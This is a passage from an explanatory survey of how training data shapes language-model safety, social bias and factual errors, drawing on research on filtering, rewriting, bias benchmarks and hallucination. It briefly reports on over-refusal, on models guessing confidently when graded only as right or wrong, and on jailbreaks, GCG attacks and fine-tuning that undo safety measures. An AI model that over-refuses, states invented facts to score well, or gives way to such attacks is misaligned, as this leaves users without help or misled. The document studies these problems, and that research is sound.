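Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose didn't fall significantly, while results on maths varied with the threshold. But the unfiltered model already scored close to chance on the weapons questions, so there was little knowledge for the filter to prevent, and about two thirds of it remained. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the other third. Their experiment supports the claim that a targeted filter can leave knowledge of related science intact, but it is much weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* that filtering keeps a model from learning the harmful material.

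### Filtering single tokens

A document can be mostly harmless and still contain a dangerous passage. Models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this example to argue for filtering tokens instead of whole documents. Their simplest method leaves the text in place but ignores flagged tokens when it calculates the training loss:

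$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. Flagged tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder in the input.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These are too small to learn much about weapons, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping general biology. With the stricter token filter, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

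The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Anthropic found a similar pattern with GRAM, a method that stores dual-use knowledge in a module that developers can switch off. GRAM matched data filtering at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and switching off the module had a larger effect in larger models. These results are encouraging, but all the models were smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models. A much larger model may work out dangerous details from general science that no reasonable filter would remove.

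Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, their token-filtered models refused medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, although a model that has no knowledge of a topic might be expected to have trouble identifying what to refuse. Experiments on toxic language have given less reassuring results.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Removal also discards facts that a model should learn. A web page about lynchings in the United States is disturbing, but a model that never learned about them would be worse at history and would not behave any better. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept much of this material, in altered form, in the training data for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

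The researchers scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using two classifiers and keeping the higher score. A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3, adding context and warnings. In one example, a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Documents scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The model then turned these dialogues into essays that the paper calls moral education.

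Maini and colleagues also labelled unsafe text by inserting a warning token at a random 5% of positions. While the finished model generates text, a search program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token.

The researchers then gave all the models the same kind of safety fine-tuning, after which almost no attacks succeeded on any of them. Differences between the models appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them further on school maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety.

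| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8 |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1 |
| Moral education added | 20.0 |
| Warning tokens added (full method) | 8.4 |

Removing every document with a score above 0 made the model slightly easier to attack than using ordinary web text. Each of the other changes made it harder to attack. Maini and colleagues say the essays on moral education taught the model why some requests are harmful. But they added the changes in a fixed order, so we can't tell from the table how well the essays would have worked without the refusal dialogues. The timing of the warning tokens mattered, since attack success was about 30% when they first appeared in fine-tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026)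 also found that safety measures worked best when started at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

The paper is less clear about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its results section reports no apparent loss on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

Rewriting and labelling harmful text help a model treat a topic responsibly, but both preserve information. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained on labelled dangerous text still learns what is in it, and a jailbreak may extract that information. Removal is therefore safer for weapons instructions.

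### The case for keeping some toxic text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) goes further and argues that some toxic text should stay in the corpus unaltered. Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts some of a model's activations away from the direction that represents toxicity as the model generates text.

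The table compares models trained on clean text with models whose training data was 10% 4chan. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen prompts, clean → 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean → 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 |
| Asking the model to be respectful | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 → 37.6 | 28.0 → 25.8 |
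| DPO | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but after each treatment, the model trained on it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The improvement was small for supervised fine-tuning and large for DPO and steering. With steering, raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the results worse, though they were still better than with no 4chan text.

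Li and colleagues explain this by how well the model separates toxicity from other concepts. If $v_i$ is the direction that represents concept $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 0.5 if the nearest one is at 60 degrees. In a toy model, concepts that were rare in the training data had high entanglement, so pushing the model away from one of them would disturb others too. Simple classifiers could also detect toxicity slightly better from the activations of a model trained with 4chan text than from those of one trained without it. This fits the finding in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to write it but also worse at recognising it.

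The evidence that toxic data helps against jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, the GCG attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with toxic data, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. Without steering, the rates were 80% and 82%, respectively.

These results are compatible with *Deep Ignorance* because they concern a different kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Instructions for growing a virus are precise and appear in few documents, so a model that never sees them can't easily reconstruct them. But a model needs no rare facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. It can pick up these behaviours from ordinary text or a few examples in a prompt, and it may need to have seen them to learn to avoid them.

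To test this, they attacked two models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one of them on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and much easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Image generators may have the same weakness. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators produced some unsafe pictures even when a filter had removed every unsafe picture it could find, and that fine-tuning them on only safe pictures made this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

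The distinction is still a hypothesis, based on studies that used small models and differed in many other ways. But it gives developers a reasonable starting point, which is to remove text about weapons and be more cautious about removing all offensive text.

### What laboratories say they filter

Rathi and Radford say that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering for safety. Few give details. In documentation for an open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing its existing filters for weapons material. EleutherAI pointed out at the time that no provider had described how it filtered data, how much it removed or how the filtering affected the model. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies don't disclose this for competitive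 reasons and because they are concerned about copyright.

The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data. They also trained a separate safety model and later merged its behaviour into the final model. They say they will filter future training data for individual harms.

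## Using training data to reduce social bias

Developers also choose training data to change how a model treats different groups of people. Researchers usually measure social bias by checking either whether a model's answer changes when only a group term in the prompt changes, or whether the model relies on a stereotype when the prompt leaves out the facts needed to answer. For example, a model might rate a CV lower when the name on it changes from Emily to Lakisha, or assume without evidence that the older of two colleagues is the forgetful one.

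Answers should sometimes differ between groups. For example, advice on cancer screening should depend on the patient's sex. The tests therefore use questions whose answers should be the same for every group.

### WinoBias and BBQ

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, studied programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person. Their test set, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. A pair of sentences on its pattern would be:

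- The lawyer hired the secretary because he needed help with the filing.
- The lawyer hired the secretary because she needed help with the filing.

In both sentences the pronoun refers to the lawyer, because the person who needs help does the hiring. A program that gets "he" right and "she" wrong is relying on the fact that most American lawyers are men. WinoBias also has easier sentences in which the grammar shows who the pronoun refers to, such as "The lawyer met the secretary and then thanked her for the help." A program passes if it does equally well on sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it.

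*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests what models do when a question leaves out the facts needed to answer it. In one item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths lesson to talk to the teacher, and the model is asked who is bad at maths. It can choose the girl, the boy or an answer such as "not known", which is the only correct one. A longer version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing. The correct answer is then "the girl", so a model can't do well by always choosing "not known".

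Each item also comes with the opposite question, "Who is good at maths?", which helps distinguish a stereotype from a general habit of answering "the girl". The full set has 58,492 questions in nine categories, including age, religion and disability.

The bias score for questions with missing facts is

$$s = (1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1\right)$$

Here $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that name one of the two people, and $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model correctly answers "not known" to 60 of 100 questions and names a person in the other 40, and 30 of those 40 answers fit the stereotype. Its score is $0.4 \times (2 \times 0.75 - 1) = 0.2$, or 20%. The score is zero if half of the answers that name a person fit the stereotype, and negative if fewer do.

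Of the models that Parrish and colleagues tested, the most capable was the most likely to follow stereotypes when it guessed without enough information. About 77% of those guesses fitted the stereotype, compared with 56% for the smallest model. All the models were much more accurate when given the facts, but they still scored up to 3.4 percentage points higher when the correct answer fitted the stereotype.

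A high bias score on *BBQ* is stronger evidence of bias than a low score is of its absence. Parrish and colleagues warn that most of the test's categories rest on only about 25 templates, all reflecting stereotypes common in the United States. *PBBQ*, a Persian test with the same design, uses stereotypes from Iranian society instead of translating American ones. *PBBQ* (2025) reports that seven models showed bias overall on 12 of its 16 topics.

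### Swapping the gendered words

Zhao and colleagues traced part of the bias to OntoNotes, the corpus on which the programs had trained. Over 80% of the people it refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely to include a job title. Their remedy, a form of counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of the corpus with the genders reversed. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The nurse said that she had lost her keys, so Mary drove her home." The method has four steps:

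1. A program replaces names with placeholders, so "Mary" becomes "E1" and nobody has to choose a male equivalent.
2. It swaps gendered words, such as "she" for "he" and "mother" for "father". Zhao and colleagues built the word list by paying people to rewrite phrases for the other gender.
3. It fixes the grammar. "Her" has to become "his" before "keys" but "him" after "drove", so the program checks each word's part of speech. The result is "The nurse said that he had lost his keys, so E1 drove him home."
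4. The developers train on both versions.

In the earlier example of the nurse's coat, adding a swapped copy of every sentence turns the 70–30 split between "her" and "his" into an even one. The model can still learn everything else from the sentences, such as that nurses wear coats.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on a neural network and also changed its word embeddings. The network started from ready-made embeddings in which "programmer" tends to be closer to "man" than to "woman", so they replaced these with a version that other researchers had corrected. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, on the harder WinoBias sentences in the development set.

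| Changes to the network | Sentences that fit the stereotype | Sentences that go against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 49.4 |
| Names replaced | 73.5 | 51.2 |
| Names replaced, embeddings corrected | 67.2 | 59.3 |
| Names replaced, swapped copy added | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| All three | 63.9 | 62.8 |

Swapping narrowed the gap slightly more than correcting the embeddings did, and the two together nearly closed it. The network's average score barely changed, because it lost about as much on stereotypical sentences as it gained on the others. It had been getting many of the stereotypical ones right by relying on gender. Its score on ordinary text fell only from 67.7 to 66.3.

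Swapping helped much less with an older program that used lists of how often each noun appears in male and female contexts, because changing the training text does little to reduce bias that comes from another source. Swapping cut that program's gap on the harder sentences from 9.1 to 7.7 points, whereas balancing the lists cut it to 0.2.

The method also depends on each word having a clear counterpart, which is often not the case:

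- **Names.** A name can indicate ethnicity as well as gender, and Parrish and colleagues call names a highly imperfect proxy for either. Replacing them with placeholders avoids the problem in training but does nothing to correct what a model has already learned about names.
- **Other languages.** In Spanish, "la enfermera cansada" (the tired nurse) becomes "el enfermero cansado". The article, noun and adjective all change, so swapping pronouns isn't enough.
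- **Traits without a simple opposite.** BBQ uses 11 labels for religion alone, and often needs phrases written for a particular template to indicate age, disability or income. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in a sentence about fasting for Ramadan would also make it false.

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds that methods designed for ordinary language, including this one, don't transfer directly to program code.

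### PALMS and the choice of values

Developers can also write examples of the answers they want a model to give. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on just 80 questions and answers.

The researchers first chose eight sensitive topics, including injustice, health and terrorism, and wrote down a position on each. On human characteristics, for instance, the model should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy beauty standards. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. Ten questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted topics on which the model had done badly. The other 70 covered broad subjects, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

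For comparison, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They tested all the models on 40 new questions, 34 of which had no close match in the training set, and used three measures:

- People who didn't know which model had written an answer rated how well it matched the stated position, from 1 to 5.
- Perspective, an automatic classifier, estimated how likely a reader was to find the answer toxic.
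- The researchers counted which descriptive words the models used most often for each gender, religion and race.

PALMS improved the human ratings at every model size, with larger gains in larger models. In the 175-billion-parameter model, the average rating for injustice and inequality rose from 2.79 to 3.87. The largest gain was on human characteristics, from 2.55 to 4.35, and the smallest was on terrorism, from 3.26 to 3.47. Toxicity scores also fell most in the largest models. The models trained on books and Wikipedia scored between the original and PALMS models on toxicity, so good writing explains part of that improvement. But those passages weren't answers to questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the chosen values from the effect of training on careful answers.

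The word counts were less encouraging. The largest model's most common word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", while two smaller PALMS models produced "Isil" and "Terrorism". For women, the original models' top words included a slur and references to motherhood and body parts. PALMS models tended to produce words for personality traits, such as "independent", but also produced "tomboy". Solaiman and Dennison describe some of these results as new biases.

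The human ratings measure agreement with positions that Solaiman and Dennison wrote, drawing on US law and human rights principles. One test question was why American prisons hold so many Black and Brown people. The PALMS model's answer cited poverty and the history of slavery. Solaiman and Dennison criticised it for leaving out racism in the justice system, but people with different politics might criticise it for other reasons. Of the raters, 74% were white and 6% were Black, so they did not represent everyone affected.

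Solaiman and Dennison say no single organisation should decide what behaviour is appropriate everywhere. They also think training on a small dataset could, in theory, make GPT-3 support nearly any position. This method therefore makes it easier for a community to adapt a model to its own values, but also for someone to give it harmful ones.

### How cleaning the data can add bias

Developers can introduce bias even when they only mean to remove offensive text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens of web text. C4's creators had discarded every page that contained a word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive words out of search suggestions.

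Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages by subject and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be discarded. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the discarded pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

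The blocklist also removed far more text in some dialects than in others:

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2 |
| Other English | 7.2 |

A model trained on tweets and census data labeled the dialects, so the exact percentages are uncertain for web pages. But the differences are large, and African American English made up only 0.07% of the pages that remained.

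Replacing the blocklist with a classifier doesn't solve the problem. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. The strictest filter did reduce toxicity. When the prompt was harmless, the chance that Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic fell from 44% to 17%.

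But filtering also made the models worse at predicting text, especially text by or about minority groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on those about female actors. Their predictions also worsened more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English.

The Perspective classifier was part of the problem. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that Perspective rated as probably toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human readers judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored as most toxic from strongly detoxified models to be harmless. A developer who used Perspective both to filter the data and to check the result could therefore mistake a loss of harmless text for progress.

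*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports similar damage from four ways of detoxifying GPT-2. One fine-tuned the model on harmless comments, and the other three used a classifier or a second language model to steer its output. One of the steering methods raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Human judges also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African American English.

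Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the toxicity data. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in the toxic examples. A classifier can then learn to treat the words themselves as toxic, much as a safety-trained model can learn to refuse any request containing "kill". Better labels would help, though Xu and colleagues note that they may cost more to collect.

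### Hiring decisions and open-ended answers in newer models

The WinoBias, PALMS and detoxification experiments used models that are now several years old. Recent audits show that bias persists in newer models, but not always in the expected direction.

Hiring audits borrow a method from studies of human employers. As *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers give a model identical CVs under different names and compare its judgements. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this method to test 14 models for racial bias, from GPT-3.5 to recent frontier models, with 24,024 pairs of applications per model. It found that the direction of the bias had reversed across model generations. Only one model favoured White-coded names, and it also favoured male-coded ones. Models that favoured Black-coded names tended to favour female-coded names too.

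A preference for a group that has historically faced discrimination is still bias under the definition used here, because changing only the name changes the judgement. Overcorrection in later training might explain the reversal, but audits of finished models can't show which part of the training caused it.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. It also notes a conflicting result and suggests that task framing and gendered language in job descriptions may explain the difference. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the choice of test can affect the result about as much as demographic bias does.

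Measured bias also depends on the answer format. BBQ offers fixed choices, including "not known", but a model writing a story has to invent details about its characters. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) notes that moving from fixed choices to free writing has changed findings about bias in other studies.

*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models that take both images and text showed the least bias on exam-style questions, more when explaining a term, and the most when writing stories. Commercial models were less biased than open ones on average, but even GPT-5, the strongest model tested, showed clear gender and racial bias in its stories. Training a model to choose "not known" on questions like BBQ's may therefore leave much of the bias in its open-ended writing.

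## Using training data to reduce factual errors

Answering "not known" is as useful for factual questions as for those in BBQ, because a model that never admits ignorance has to invent an answer when it doesn't know one. Causes of false answers include wrong or rare facts in the pretraining data, fine-tuning on answers the model doesn't know, and scoring that gives more credit for a guess than for "I don't know". Each cause needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

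### Wrong facts and rare facts

A model can learn a false statement from its training data as easily as a true one. Fine-tuning corrects some of these errors, and Kalai and colleagues give common misconceptions and conspiracy theories as examples. These are probably easier to fix than other errors because developers know what they are.

Errors about rarely mentioned facts are harder to reduce. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different incorrect title, and none gave the right year. Models seldom make this kind of mistake about Einstein's dissertation, which many texts mention. Removing false statements from the corpus doesn't help with Kalai's dissertation, just as it doesn't help with his birthday.

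Some errors don't come from the data. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of individual letters, so the spelling isn't directly available to it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the data can't explain the difference.

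### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

People or other models write most fine-tuning answers, which may contain facts that the model being trained hasn't learned. Suppose an example pairs the question "Where is Benedict?" with the answer "Hubbard County", but the model learned nothing about Benedict in pretraining. The model might learn this one fact, but it might also learn to name a plausible place whenever it hasn't learned the answer.

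Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized base model from Google. They used short questions about people, places and works, and first measured what the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

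- Highly known: the most likely answer was right every time.
- Maybe known: the most likely answer was right some of the time.
- Weakly known: the most likely answer was never right, but a random sample sometimes was.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers was right. This group held 36% of the questions.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large training sets with different shares of facts the model didn't already know. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

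The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference at this stage. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and its test accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the set contained. A simple formula fits the results well:

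$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that kind that the model has learned so far. If half of the set is unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by $8.3 \times 0.5$, or about 4 percentage points. With such a set, accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

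The researchers also trained models on one group of facts at a time. The arrows in the table run from the best stopping point to the end of training.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy on all test questions (%) | Accuracy on highly known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
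| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model answered only 56% of the highly known questions correctly, although it had always answered such questions correctly before fine-tuning. More surprisingly, the top row shows that the model did better when trained on facts it only sometimes got right than on the facts it knew best. It seems to need training to retrieve those less certain facts reliably.

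Developers can therefore stop training early or filter out the unknown facts. Early stopping is awkward when the training data covers many tasks, because each has its own best stopping point. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta's developers used filtering for Llama 3, choosing fine-tuning examples to match what the model had learned in pretraining. Their own experiment covered only one model and short answers, so it doesn't show how well filtering works for essays or long explanations.

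### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Filtering out new facts doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for a way to teach a model new facts without causing more factual errors. They repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested only on facts that the base model had always got right. The drop in accuracy therefore looks larger than in the earlier study, whose test included questions the model could never answer.

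The table gives results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Training | New facts learned (%) | Known facts outside the training set still right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
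| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights, no unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8 |
| All weights, with self-distillation | about 93 or more | 91 |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts. It suits a developer who wants to change a model's style and leave its knowledge alone. Self-distillation taught nearly all of the new facts at a much lower cost to the old ones. It first trains the model for one pass on known facts and freezes a copy as a teacher. Training then continues on the full set with this loss:

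$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the training answers. The second grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, used here to limit how much the model changes during training. Adversarial Self-Distillation also uses a frozen copy as a teacher, but its aim is to change what the model does under attack.

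The researchers then tried 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, in which facts appear only in passing. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. A judge model also preferred answers slightly more often after self-distillation than after standard fine-tuning. The paper reports a 7.4-point loss for standard fine-tuning because it measures from the highest accuracy any run reached. Measured from the original model, the loss was 2.5 points.

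Researchers also disagree about why learning new facts does harm. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts about one subject, such as where places are, caused errors on unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. They concluded that the model had learned to answer without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tested that explanation with invented facts, using realistic names in one version, such as a city called Bergadena in Greece, and random codes in the other, such as Loc_fcfb42.

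Only the new facts that used realistic names caused much forgetting, and the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The facts that used codes caused almost none, even when there were a million of them, so the model hadn't run out of room. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. The results are good evidence for interference, because a habit of answering without knowledge should form with both names and codes. But I wouldn't rule out the habit, since a model could learn to answer without knowledge about names and not about codes.

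### Training on "I don't know" and on the more accurate answer

Facts a model hasn't learned can be useful in training if the target answer is changed to express doubt. R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares each training answer with the model's own answer, then creates a new example that expresses certainty if the two agree and doubt if they differ.

Gekhman and colleagues tried a simpler version. They took a training set that was half unknown facts and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model trained without the replacement answered every question and got 43.0% right. Out of 100 questions, the number of false answers fell from 57 to about 22. The number of right answers also fell, from 43 to about 36, which is the factual counterpart of over-refusal.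 After 50 passes through the training data, accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8%.

That leaves more than a third of the model's answers wrong, so it had learned only roughly which questions it could answer correctly. The labels also go out of date, because they record which questions one model could answer correctly at one time. A developer who trains a new base model has to test every question again.

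A biography may contain nine true claims and one false one, so a single true-or-false label can't describe it accurately. In 2023, Tian and colleagues proposed a method that ranks such answers by their share of accurate claims. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a program splits each answer into separate claims. The program checks the claims against a reference text or estimates their accuracy from how consistently the model repeats them. The answers are then paired, and DPO trains the model to prefer the one with the larger share of accurate claims, such as nine out of ten over six out of ten. A model could raise this share by saying less, so evaluators also need to count how many true claims remain.

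Because the model wrote both answers, this method is less likely to train it to state facts it never learned. An experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), cited by Gekhman and colleagues, suggests that this matters. A model fine-tuned on text from a pretrained model was more factual than one fine-tuned on text whose writer could look things up. The second kind of text was probably more accurate, but it contained more information that was new to the model.

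In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence along with its answer. The model earns one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer therefore loses 0.81 points if the model states 90% confidence, but only 0.09 points if it states 30%.

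### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that it will be hard to reduce factual errors with such methods as long as the main tests of language models reward guessing. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing never scores worse on average, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading instructions might still place "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

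Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ should then answer only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, so the guess with a 30% chance scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ and silence is better. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and even a model that is 80% sure should keep quiet.

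In the results of Gekhman and colleagues, the scoring rule changes which model ranks higher. With right-or-wrong grading, the model that answered everything scores 43 out of 100 and the one that could say "I don't know" scores 36. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, the first scores −14 and the second about +14. Leaderboards usually use right-or-wrong grading, so a developer who relied on one to pick a model would reject the more honest one.

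Some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and so do some hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise the best model depends on an unstated penalty. They want the tests that developers already compete on to deduct marks for wrong answers too, since one more specialised benchmark won't outweigh the rest.

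The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it is less certain that it explains why models still guess when they are unsure. The paper includes no experiment on whether training under the new rule reduces this guessing, and it assumes that developers tune their models towards these tests. It does reproduce an OpenAI result for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's confidence matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Something in the later training therefore made the model's confidence a worse guide to when it should decline to answer, but the comparison doesn't show that scoring was the cause.

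Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a list of known questions and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. That is true, but nobody would want to use such a system. They also cite proofs by other researchers that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The practical question is how much usefulness a model loses for a given reduction in errors.

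Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories are crude. The categories don't reflect that a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong birthday, or that a model can also express doubt by leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant. Letting a model search the web reduces errors, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### Questions written to fool a model

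Developers also use adversarial training to reduce plain mistakes, by training models on questions that people wrote to make a model answer wrongly. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) applied this to natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. People wrote the examples in three rounds, each against a newly trained model. Training on the dataset gave the best results at the time on several established tests. *Beat the AI* (2020), the source of the AdversarialQA dataset, applied the same method to reading comprehension questions whose answers are phrases in a given passage. Training on these questions improved results on other adversarial questions, by an amount that depended on which models the researchers used to collect the questions and which models they trained.

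Neither result shows that adversarial questions are better than the same number of ordinary ones from the same writers. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 paid workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. All the workers saw passages from the same pool of 10,000, taken from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and received the same basic pay. Those in the adversarial groups also earned 15 cents for each question the model got wrong.

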